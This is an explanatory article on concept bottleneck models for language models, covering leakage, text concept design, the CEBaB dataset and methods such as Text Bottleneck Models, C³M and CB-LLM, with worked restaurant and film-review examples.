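# Concept bottlenecks and concept-based explanations for language models

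## What a concept bottleneck is and where it sits in a language model

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a predictive model that scores an input on a list of named properties. The model then computes its output from those scores. For a restaurant review, the properties might be the quality of the food, the service and the price, and the output might be whether the reviewer recommends the place. A person can look at the scores to see what the output is based on, and can correct any score that is wrong. Such models existed by 2009 for recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that went straight from input to answer soon became more accurate. Researchers returned to the idea around 2020, again mostly for images, and by 2023 they were applying it to language models.

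The definition that most later work uses comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Write x for the input, y for the target and c for a vector of k concepts. A concept predictor g maps the input to predicted scores, ĉ = g(x), and a readout f maps those scores to a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The chain is x → c → y, and f has no other access to x. Training needs examples that carry both a target and concept labels, and it reduces two measures of error. The concept loss L_C compares each predicted score with its label; the task loss L_Y compares the prediction with the target. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all training examples,

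L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where λ sets how much the concepts weigh against the target. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels instead, so that f receives predicted scores only at test time.

In Koh and colleagues' two image tasks, the constraint did little harm to accuracy. A joint bottleneck with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, graded arthritis in knee x-rays with a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the same kind of network trained without concept labels. On photographs of 200 bird species, a joint bottleneck with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the network without concept labels.

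### A restaurant review, scored and corrected

A model must predict whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant from the review "Wonderful dumplings. Our waiter disappeared for forty minutes, and the bill was a steal, by which I mean robbery." She does not recommend it. Each concept gets +1 if the review is favourable about it, −1 if unfavourable and 0 if it gives no verdict. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use the same three options (positive, negative, unknown) for restaurant reviews in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*. The readout multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The sum, z, is a logit, which the function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns into a probability. The weights below are illustrative.

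| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Service | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Price | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Logit | | | +1.3 | | −0.3 |
| Probability of "recommends" | | | 0.79 | | 0.43 |

The price score is wrong, presumably because "a steal" usually appears in praise. A reader of the table can spot the error, set the score to −1 and recompute the prediction, which is then correct.

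That correction is an intervention, which means changing a concept score by hand and passing the new value through the readout. When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones on the x-rays, correcting two concepts out of ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Intervening can also increase the error, as it did slightly in an x-ray model with a very low λ. An intervention concerns only the model, so it does not predict what the reviewer would have written if the restaurant had cut its prices. It also differs from editing the raw input to add or remove a concept, which *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists as a separate option. Here, that would mean rewriting the sentence about the bill.

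The scores in the table are hard, meaning each takes one of a few fixed values. A soft score keeps the concept predictor's uncertainty, for instance as the probability of "favourable" minus the probability of "unfavourable". The same review might get soft scores of 0.9 for food, −0.8 for service and 0.2 for price, which give a logit of 0.71 and a probability of 0.67. Soft scores arguably summarise a sentence containing a sarcastic joke better than hard ones. Many bottlenecks use them, partly for this extra detail and partly because they make joint training easier.

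The extra detail also creates a problem called leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the output beyond what the concepts' names cover. Suppose the food score is 0.93 for short, delighted reviews and 0.88 for long, grudging ones, all of which praise the food. That difference isn't part of what "food" means, but a readout can still use it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the data, trained a concept predictor for "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a readout to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true concept labels were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probability that a digit is a four depends on how far its image lies from the boundary between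 fours and everything else, and that distance carries a good deal of information about which other digit it is.

The way a model is trained affects leakage, though less than one might hope. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave x-ray models a single concept each. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 of a predictor given the concept's true value, so their scores clearly carried information beyond the concept. Sequential and independent training came much closer to the true-value predictor, but sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage, since the digit experiment used it and leaked anyway. Hard scores leak less. In the synthetic tests of *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), where the concepts held no information about the target, soft scores still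 gave high accuracy, while hard scores brought it back to around 0.5. Even so, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an input than one would expect.

Papers measure leakage in different ways. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A learned score has task leakage if it shares more information with the target than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage if it shares more with another concept than the true concept does. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts only what soft scores add to hard ones, so a hard bottleneck has zero leakage by definition. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how much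 more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses leakage in a model with mediocre accuracy.

### Where the bottleneck can sit

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the token in its context. The output head, the model's last component, has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a row gives that token's logit, and the logits together determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. To make a classifier, one replaces the head with one that has a row for each class and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A related kind of model produces a text embedding, a single vector for a whole text, and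 gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The reason to add a concept layer is that a single coordinate of a hidden state or an embedding does not usually stand for anything a person could name.

A bottleneck can sit outside the language model, which then works as an annotator. Someone asks the model, for example, whether a review complains about price, records the answer, and fits a small separate predictor to the answers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes Text Bottleneck Models as working this way, with GPT-4 supplying the scores and a linear model as the predictor. The predictor uses only these scores, but how GPT-4 arrives at them remains opaque.

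A concept bottleneck can also sit inside the model, as a layer between the hidden states and the output. Tan and colleagues write an ordinary fine-tuned classifier as x → z → y, where z is the model's internal representation of the text, and insert a layer of concept scores to get x → z → c → y. Sun and colleagues also insert a concept layer, but they train it to match the similarity between the embeddings of the text and of each concept's name, so no language model has to label anything. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight, as in the restaurant table. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small concept modules to several layers of a model rather than only at the end, train them without concept labels, and look for names for the concepts afterwards.

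The third place for a bottleneck is in the text itself. One model reads the review and writes an explanation ("good food, but slow service and a very high bill"), and a second predictor uses only that explanation. This is the loosest arrangement because it has no fixed list of scores, and the explanation can reveal the answer (label leakage).

All of these differ from post-hoc explanation, which explains a model after it has been trained. Post-hoc methods look for concepts in the hidden states of a model that was not trained with them, often using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from those states. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues found that probes on a standard network got 9% of concepts wrong, against 3% for scores read directly from a bottleneck. A larger problem, which Guide Labs raises in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is that a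 successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about a concept, but not whether the output depends on it. Guide Labs has an interest in this objection because it builds language models with concept layers, but the objection is sound. Koh and colleagues had made much the same point, that one cannot test whether a concept mattered without a clean way to change that concept alone.

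### When the explanation is true of the model

A reader of the uncorrected table would conclude that the model predicted a recommendation because of the food and the price, despite the service. This explanation is true only if the price score measures price, nothing except the three scores influences the output, and a person can follow how the scores produce the output. A bottleneck can fail any of these conditions and still predict well.

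Suppose the price score actually responds to how angry a review sounds. Angry reviewers tend to complain about the bill, so the score usually agrees with the price labels, and anger predicts the target well. Then a cheerful reviewer mentions that the place is expensive, and the score comes out at +1. When a user corrects it to −1, the logit drops by 1.6, as it would if the review were angry, because training fitted the score's weight to tone rather than price.

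Something similar seems to have happened with the birds. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, which have since become the standard test for concept bottlenecks. Models are trained with the same concept labels for every image of a species, whether or not the wing is visible. Those labels match what human annotators saw in the individual pictures only about 82% of the time. Published models predict the labels far more accurately than that (the 3% concept error quoted earlier is an example), so they must be inferring some concepts from the species. Classifiers that received the annotators' own labels identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one crowd worker per image, and Saralajew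 and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference and not a ceiling, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The numbers need not carry over to text, but the mechanism would. If price is labelled favourable in every five-star review, the price score will learn to detect five-star reviews.

The scores can also be good without accounting for the whole prediction. Suppose the restaurant model had a fourth, unnamed quantity that the network computed directly from the text, and that it contributed −2.0 for this review. The logit would be 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, and the model would correctly predict that the reviewer does not recommend the place, even though the three visible scores, including the mistaken one for price, would together still favor a recommendation. This extra path from the text to the prediction is called a side channel. Designers often add one on purpose to make up for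 concepts missing from the list, most commonly in text generators. In some models the side channel is less obvious. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector as well as a score, and Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the scores alone, because the vectors held information about the species that the scores did not.

Ranjbar and colleagues partly check whether a model relies on its concepts by deleting those that most support a prediction and comparing the effect with deleting the same number at random. If the targeted deletion does much more damage, the model relies on those concepts. It may also rely on other things, and the concepts may not mean what their names suggest, as Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge. Guide Labs requires only that the named variables account for at least a stated fraction of the output and that the model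 report the rest.

Researchers disagree about how strict a bottleneck should be. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, so some leakage is benign as long as correcting the scores still improves the predictions. This is persuasive as an argument about usefulness. He also argues that incomplete concepts prevent any bottleneck, leaky or not, from fully explaining its predictions, but this seems to me to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the thing being predicted. A restaurant model that lacks a concept for noise will misjudge reviews that complain about noise. But if it has no leakage and no side channel, its three scores fully explain each wrong prediction, even though they don't explain the reviewer's opinion.

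With three concepts and three possible values for each, the readout f has only 27 possible inputs, so one could print all of its outputs on a page even if it were a neural network. The largest vocabulary that Sun and colleagues use has 476 concepts for 14 classes, or 6,664 weights, and they add a penalty during training that pushes most of the weights to zero. A network in place of the weighted sum might predict just as well, but then the importance of price could depend on the food score, and no single number would describe it. A linear readout is easier to read but may benefit less from corrections to the concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network that served as their x-ray readout with a linear one, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

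## What counts as a concept in a text

A concept in a text often has no specific words to point to, whereas someone who labels a bird's wing as blue can point to the blue in the photograph. *Aspect based sentiment analysis as fine grained opinion mining* reproduces two neighbouring sentences about a sushi restaurant from SemEval 2016, a public dataset of labelled reviews. The first praises the sea urchin and is labelled "food quality, positive", along with the position of the words "sea urchin". The second begins "It melted in my little mouth" and never names a food. It has the same label, but the field for the words that refer to the food contains only "NULL". A reader has to infer from the previous sentence that "it" is the sea urchin.

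Labelling is slow for the same reason. Tan and colleagues note that an annotator may have to read a whole text to label one concept. Ranjbar and colleagues add that useful text concepts are often specific to one task, built from other concepts, dependent on context and hard to list in advance.

### Five kinds of text concept

Researchers use the word for at least five kinds of label, which can give different scores to the same sentence.

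Each concept in the previous section's restaurant model paired an aspect, such as food, with a polarity of positive, negative or unknown. This format comes from aspect-based sentiment analysis, which predicts opinions about the parts of a product or service. Tan and colleagues use it but also allow broader concepts that run through a whole text. Their concepts for film reviews include emotional arousal as well as acting and cinematography.

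A concept can also be a yes/no question, such as "Does the reviewer complain about the price?", with the answer stored as 1 or 0. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) extend this to questions with several allowed answers in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Each of their concepts has a name, a description, a question, a list of answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a table that turns answers into numbers. For "Build Quality" in product reviews, the guide lists sturdiness and good materials as grounds for "positive" and flimsiness for "negative". This is the most explicit of the five kinds of concept, since anyone who disputes a score can check it against the guide.

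Sun and colleagues use short phrases, such as "overpriced food", rather than questions. They score a phrase c against a text x by taking the dot product of their embeddings, E(c)·E(x). This takes very little computation, but the score is a degree of similarity, with no fixed threshold above which "overpriced food" is true of a review.

A class label can also serve as a concept. A news archive already sorted into world, sport, business and technology supplies four concepts without further labelling. These concepts are useful when the model outputs something else, such as an article that a user wants to be about sport, but not when it predicts the section itself.

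Finally, a concept can be a tag on a token or a chunk of text. In "Wonderful dumplings, but our waiter disappeared", the first two words would be tagged "praises the food" and the rest "complains about the service". Such tags suit models that generate text, because they produce it piece by piece, and some developers use the tags in pretraining.

### The CEBaB restaurant reviews

Tan et al. and Ludan et al. both test their models on CEBaB. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al. (2022) built this dataset around four aspects of restaurants: food, service, ambiance and noise. They started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of American restaurants, all written in 2010, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit and label them.

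In the editing phase, a worker rewrote a review to change only one aspect. One example in the paper starts with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Calling the lobster terrible makes the food aspect negative, and removing the mention of lobster makes it unknown. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or "can't tell", which the dataset records as unknown. Five workers also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

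The workers agreed well, at least by the paper's measure of whether three or more of the five chose the same label. The majority chose the label the editor intended in 99% of the aspect edits, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. The share of aspect labels with no majority ranged from 0.8% for noise to 1.9% for ambiance.

These figures somewhat overstate how much people agree about concepts in text. With three options, five people choosing at random would produce a majority 63% of the time. Most of the texts are also edits that people wrote to make an aspect clear, so people would probably disagree more about ordinary reviews. Whenever a text had no majority label, Abraham and colleagues put it and all its related versions in the training set. This makes testing cleaner, but it means that accuracy on the CEBaB test set is measured only on reviews that people could agree about.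 Abraham and colleagues endorse using the dataset only for research on sentiment models and for assessing explanation methods.

Fleiss's kappa is a stricter measure because it corrects for chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In DaSCI's *TripR-2020Large dataset*, three experienced researchers labelled aspects in 2,522 review sentences and reached 0.66. That is respectable for careful annotators with a manual, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with CEBaB's.

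### Absence, negation and "unknown"

The review comment "Zero complaints about the service" contains the word "complaints" but is not a complaint. It also differs from a review that doesn't mention the service, as a comparison of five invented reviews shows.

| Review | Service aspect | Complains about the service? | Praises the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The waiter was rude." | Negative | Yes | No |
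| "The waiter was charming." | Positive | No | Yes |
| "Zero complaints about the service." | Positive, if mildly | No | Arguably |
| "Wonderful dumplings." | Unknown | No | No |
| "Charming waiter, rude manager." | No label fits | Yes | Yes |

The complaint question has the same answer for the reviews that mention the charming waiter, the absence of complaints and the dumplings, although only the first two contain evidence that the service was acceptable. It takes both questions to distinguish praise, criticism, silence and a mixed verdict.

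The difference between criticizing something and not mentioning it matters for prediction. In CEBaB, changing food from negative to unknown raised the overall rating by an average of 1.37 stars, and changing it from positive to unknown lowered it by 1.02. Ratings therefore tend to fall between those two cases when a review doesn't mention the food, and a model given only whether a review praises the food will treat not mentioning it the same as criticizing it.

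Coding the three labels as −1, 0 and +1 avoids that mistake, but with a single weight it assumes that moving from criticism to silence changes the rating as much as moving from silence to praise. For service, removing a complaint raised the rating by an average of 0.91 stars, while removing praise lowered it by 0.53. These averages are a rough guide because they come from different sets of reviews, but they suggest that a complaint about service affects the rating more than a compliment does. Separate weights for "praises" and "complains" would allow for this difference.

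Even when annotators distinguish a text that doesn't mention a concept from one that is vague or mixed about it, designers often discard the distinction. Ludan and colleagues' "Build Quality" concept has separate answers for "uncertain" and "not applicable", but both become 0. "Uncertain" covers vague remarks as well as reviews that mention both good and bad points. The readout therefore receives the same value for a review that never mentions construction as for one that describes a solid frame and a broken hinge.

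Phrase similarity can fail to distinguish a concept from its negation. "Zero complaints about the service" shares its subject and most of its words with the phrase "complaints about the service", so the two may well get similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. Sun and colleagues point out that a negative score is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. They set all negative activations in their concept layer to zero before the readout, which treats both cases as absence.

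People also find it hard to label concepts that a text doesn't mention. In one CEBaB edit, a worker removed the mention of food from a review, leaving "I liked the restaurant a lot". Four labellers marked food as unknown, but one marked it positive. For "Every request was honored and very friendly staff", two out of five marked food positive. Presumably they inferred that a happy customer had eaten well. That guess is reasonable, but it makes a bad label for the text because the food score then partly reflects the overall verdict. The majority vote hides the problem here, but a model trained on the proportion of votes would learn some of it.

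Lukewarm opinions do not clearly fit any of the three labels. For example, "The food was average, but the service was terrible" received three negative votes for food, one unknown and one positive.

Readers usually handle irony better than word-by-word definitions of a concept do. In "Loved shouting across the table", the judgment of noise is negative, although the sentence never mentions noise and opens with a word of praise. An annotator asked about noise can answer correctly if they recognize the irony. The correct tag for "loved" depends on later words, which a generator reading from left to right has not yet processed.

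A concept can also be true of one sentence of a review but false of the review as a whole. "The soup was cold. Everything else was superb" contains a complaint about food, but the overall verdict on the food is favourable. "Does the reviewer complain about any of the food?" and "Does the reviewer like the food overall?" are both good concepts, and the label "food" could mean either. Tagging each sentence records both opinions correctly, but the readout then has to combine them.

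### Other things called concepts

All five kinds of concept start with a name or description, but other researchers use the word for things that are named later or never. Ludan and colleagues distinguish their own concepts from the latent concepts that post-hoc methods look for in the neurons of trained language models. The name of a latent concept is a hypothesis about what the network has learned, whereas the name of a concept in a bottleneck is a specification the network is supposed to meet. Either can be wrong, but a specification exists before training, so people can label texts according to it without looking at the model. Ludan and colleagues also describe an earlier system, SelfExplain, that treats every phrase in a text as a concept, including "for days" and "the lack of". This produces hundreds of thousands of concepts, while their own models use at most 30 per dataset.

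In Meta's Large Concept Models, a concept is a sentence, represented by an embedding. The model predicts the embedding of the next sentence instead of the next token. Like other embeddings, a sentence embedding has no named coordinates that a reader could correct.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" in a sense further from ordinary usage. Its model averages the hidden states of four consecutive tokens, divides the result into segments, and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 learned codes. The number of segments equals the number of attention heads, so the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 heads, has 64¹² possible combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹. Liu and colleagues call this a concept vocabulary, but its entries have no names. The model adds the predicted concept to the token's hidden state,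 which continues to the output, so the model is not a bottleneck either.

These codes are meant to improve language modelling. Liu and colleagues report that their model matched the largest standard GPT-2 with 76% of the training tokens. This is a good reason to use them, but it is not evidence about whether a person can understand a prediction.

### What makes a text concept usable

A reader should be able to check a score using only the text and the concept's definition. "Fact Checking", a concept that Ludan and colleagues' system generated for detecting fake news, fails this test. GPT-4 rated articles as fact-checkable although it had no access to outside sources, and a reader with only the article could not confirm the rating. To make checking easier, the system prompts GPT-4 to quote a passage in support of each answer. This works well for "the service was slow", but no passage can support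 "the review doesn't mention service", so the reader has to read the entire review to check it.

Different people should also give the same label. The answer to "Is the restaurant expensive?" depends on the reader's income, while the answer to "Does the reviewer say that the restaurant is expensive?" mostly doesn't. Three of the authors examined the concepts that their system had generated for six datasets and judged 6% too subjective and 9% harder to measure than the original task. Because they were assessing their own system, these figures are rough and probably don't overstate the problems.

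Finally, a concept should not be a synonym of the answer. Suppose the restaurant model had a single concept, "is a positive review". The concept's score could be accurate, the output could depend on it alone, and the readout could be one weight. The explanation would still be worthless, because it would amount to "the reviewer recommends the place because the review is positive". Ludan and colleagues' three judges found that 15% of the generated concepts performed the task directly in this way.

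The boundary between a concept and the answer isn't sharp, since any good concept predicts the answer. A reasonable test is whether the two can disagree in an ordinary text. One CEBaB text praises a jazz brunch, calls the service horrid, and has a majority rating of four stars, so service passes. "Is a positive review" fails, because it could hardly be true of a one-star review except by mistake. Whether a concept passes also depends on what the model predicts. For Yelp star ratings, Ludan and colleagues' system generated the concept "Customer Recommendation", which greatly reduced the error. In a model that predicts whether the reviewer recommends the restaurant, the same concept would be the answer.

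Labelling can turn a concept into a partial synonym for a class. Sun and colleagues ask ChatGPT for phrases typical of each class, then set a phrase's score to zero in the training labels for every text from another class. If "delicious food" is a phrase for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food gets zero for it, so the label now means "delicious food, in a positive review". On Yelp reviews, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to better concept scores, but accuracy may also have risen because the phrases had become names for the classes.

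## Text classifiers trained on concept labels from language models

Few text datasets have human concept labels like CEBaB's, so most recent classifiers get their concept labels from a language model. In a Text Bottleneck Model, the language model scores every text, including each new one at prediction time. C³M and CB-LLM use automatic labels only during training, to teach a smaller network to produce the scores. All three can come close to ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy, but CB-LLM does so partly by including information about the correct class in the concept labels.

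### Growing a concept list from errors

A Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts. Ludan and colleagues give GPT-4 a task description and some labelled texts, and ask it for a concept that would help distinguish the labels. Each concept comes with a question, which GPT-4 answers for the training texts. A linear readout then learns to predict the label from the answers.

In each later round, the system looks for texts that the current concepts fail to distinguish. Suppose the only concepts are "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". A three-star review that praises both but finds the menu limited gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. With both reviews in the prompt, GPT-4 might propose "Menu Variety". To find such cases, the system averages the prediction error over each text's ten nearest neighbours in the space of concept scores, and picks the twenty texts with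 the highest averages. A second prompt rewords ambiguous questions. The system keeps the new concept only if it improves predictions on a random sample of 100 training texts by more than a set amount. The process runs for 30 rounds.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets. Six concern sentiment or tone: film reviews, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, CEBaB, lines of poetry and hate speech. For the others, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), what a news story or patent is about, why one scientific paper cites another, or whether a news article is fake or hyperpartisan. GPT-4 queries were expensive, so most experiments used 250 texts for training and 250 for testing.

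| Model | Three sentiment classification tasks (accuracy) | Three rating tasks (mean squared error) | Six other tasks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on word frequencies | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 1.123 | 67.1% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4, up to ten examples | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |
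| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |

The comparison with GPT-4 is the most informative, because GPT-4 also supplies the bottleneck's scores. On sentiment, the bottleneck's better averages come from poetry (80.0% against GPT-4's 62.8%) and hate speech. Labels in those datasets may follow conventions that a readout can learn from 250 examples but that ten examples don't convey. On CEBaB and Yelp, asking GPT-4 directly for the star rating gave smaller errors than the bottleneck did. Small differences are weak evidence, since an accuracy of 90% on 250 texts has a standard error of about two percentage points.

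The method fell furthest behind fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on patents (46.4% against 60.4%) and fake news (75.5% against 95.0%). Ludan and colleagues suspect that such tasks don't break down into concepts whose effects can be added together. For example, whether a claim is factual can depend on when someone made it, but the model scores each concept separately. Inaccurate concept scores probably contributed too. GPT-4's answers to the concept questions matched students' answers 89% of the time for the median CEBaB concept, but only 55% for the median fake-news concept.

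Some of the accuracy also comes from concepts that nearly restate the label. Five runs on CEBaB produced similar lists, most of which included food, service, ambiance and menu variety, but the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two most accurate models both had concepts such as "Overall Restaurant Quality". The admission rule favors such concepts because it selects for better prediction, and a near-synonym of the label predicts it better than most other concepts do. The rule also admits near-duplicates. Ludan and colleagues' three judges rated 25% of the concepts redundant, though only 1% irrelevant. With just 50 training texts, accuracy peaked at about five concepts, then fell as the system added narrow ones such as "Menu Misrepresentation".

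A readable list of concepts makes some faults easy to spot. SNLI requires comparing two sentences, but the model relied partly on concepts about only one of them, such as "Hypothesis Truthfulness". Relying on a single sentence is a well-known shortcut in that dataset.

*ClinStructor* (2025) describes a system that extracts features from clinical notes in one step. It criticises Text Bottleneck Models as too expensive to scale and as tested only on simple tasks with small datasets. The datasets were small, but the tasks were more varied than this criticism suggests. Each new text also requires more GPT-4 answers as the concept list grows.

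### Learning from clean and noisy labels

Tan and colleagues avoid that expense by using the large model only to produce training labels. They add a concept layer and a linear readout to a smaller encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa. Joint training gave them the best accuracy on both targets and concepts, whereas the three ways of training a bottleneck had performed similarly on images. They suggest that a pretrained language model has enough capacity to learn both together, which aligns the concept activations better with the task labels. Leakage would also align them, and the two explanations can't be told apart by accuracy on the concept labels, which is how they measure interpretability.

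The full method, C³M, starts with some texts that have human concept labels and others that have none. ChatGPT first extends the list of concepts. For film reviews, when given the four human concepts and asked what else matters, it suggests additions such as the soundtrack. It then labels each concept in each text, using a prompt that includes one human-labelled example of each possible answer.

Simply adding these labels made the CEBaB model worse. A RoBERTa bottleneck's accuracy on star ratings fell from 71.0% to 69.9%, and its accuracy on concepts from 96.1% to 91.5%. C³M therefore blends pairs of examples during training, a technique known as MixUp. For each text i, it picks a partner j at random from the combined data and mixes their hidden representations z, concept labels c and targets y:

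λ ~ Beta(α, α),  λ̂ = max(λ, 1 − λ)

ẑ = λ̂zᵢ + (1 − λ̂)zⱼ,  ĉ = λ̂cᵢ + (1 − λ̂)cⱼ,  ŷ = λ̂yᵢ + (1 − λ̂)yⱼ

Because λ̂ is the larger of λ and 1 − λ, text i always supplies at least half of the mixture. Suppose λ̂ is 0.8, the human label for food in text i is "positive", and ChatGPT's label for food in the partner text is "negative". The model must then predict 80% positive and 20% negative. The network seldom sees a wrong ChatGPT label unmixed, so it is less likely to memorise it. The training loss is L_human + τL_ChatGPT, where L_human is the joint loss on the texts with human labels, L_ChatGPT is the joint loss on the texts that only ChatGPT labelled, and τ sets the weight of the second group.

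With mixing, the same RoBERTa model reached 72.9% accuracy on CEBaB's star ratings and 96.3% on its concepts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset reached 73.1% on the ratings, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On IMDB film reviews, where only 100 texts had human concept labels, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 99.7%. But an ordinary classifier also improved, from 84.1% to 99.1%, so most of the gain must come from the extra reviews and their sentiment labels rather than from the concepts. Both final figures are unusually high for film reviews, so the comparison between them is more useful than the absolute numbers. Concept labels helped the weakest model most. This was an LSTM, an older kind of network, whose accuracy on CEBaB rose from 40.6% to 56.5% when Tan and colleagues added a concept layer.

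To correct one of these models, a user has to turn a concept label into an activation. Tan and colleagues use the 95th percentile of a concept's training activations for "positive", the 5th for "negative" and the 50th for "unknown". Corrections with true labels substantially improved accuracy on CEBaB. Random corrections lowered accuracy, though only marginally when they affected two concepts, and mixing also limited the drop.

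Some later work avoids using large language models to label concepts, even for training. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to generate concept labels, without any from humans, and add important, identifiable concepts to the bottleneck step by step.

### CB-LLM

Asking a language model about all 476 concepts for each of DBpedia's 560,000 training texts would require more than 266 million answers. Sun and colleagues designed CB-LLM to avoid asking so many questions. Its classifier takes five steps to build.

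1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class separately. The vocabulary is the union of the lists, and M(cᵢ) denotes the class for which ChatGPT proposed concept cᵢ.
2. A sentence-embedding model E scores each concept for each training text: Sᵢ(x) = E(cᵢ)·E(x).
3. A correction step replaces these scores with S′ᵢ(x), which equals Sᵢ(x) if Sᵢ(x) > 0 and M(cᵢ) = y, the text's true class. Otherwise it equals 0.
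4. A pretrained model such as RoBERTa and a new concept layer learn together to produce activations A(x) that match the corrected scores. Training maximises the average of Sim(A(x), S′(x)), where Sim is a variant of cosine similarity.
5. The model sets negative activations to zero, giving A⁺(x), and a linear readout learns to predict the class. Training minimises the average of CE(WA⁺(x) + b, y), the usual classification loss, plus λ[α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α)½‖W‖₂²]. With α = 0.99, the penalty consists almost entirely of the absolute sizes of the weights, which drives many of them to zero.

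The four test datasets are SST2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp, AG News (four news topics) and DBpedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry).

| Accuracy with RoBERTa | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| Labels from Llama3-8B | 0.9270 | 0.9534 | 0.8972 | 0.9843 |
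| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

The third row is Sun and colleagues' own stand-in for Text Bottleneck Models and C³M, with concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. They write that CB-LLM significantly outperforms it even without correction. Their results support this with GPT-2, but with RoBERTa the uncorrected CB-LLM does worse than the stand-in on three of the four datasets, so its advantage there depends on the correction.

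### How the correction writes the answer into the labels

This example uses two invented film reviews. The first is negative: "Sparkling jokes, but the story is a slog and I left early." The second is positive: "Very funny, and the two leads are a joy together." The three concepts below come from CB-LLM's vocabulary for SST2, but the similarity scores are illustrative.

| Concept | Listed for | Negative review, before | After | Positive review, before | After |
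|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever and unexpected humor | Positive | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Great chemistry between actors | Positive | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lack of humor or wit | Negative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |

One possible readout adds the scores of the positive concepts and subtracts the score of the negative concept. Before correction, it gives 0.15 for the negative review and 0.28 for the positive one. These values are close, and the first has the wrong sign. After correction, it gives −0.40 and 0.70.

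The correction fixes the positive review's score of 0.42, which came only from sharing a subject with the concept, as the review doesn't lack humour. But it also erases a true score, since the negative review does praise the jokes, and leaves a false one, since that review still gets 0.40 for "Lack of humor or wit". The rule checks only whether a concept belongs to the right class, not whether it is true of the text.

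The corrected scores therefore fully determine the class whenever at least one concept from the true class has a positive similarity. One can identify the class by checking which class's concepts have nonzero scores, without knowing what the concepts mean. A network that learns to reproduce these scores has to learn to predict the class.

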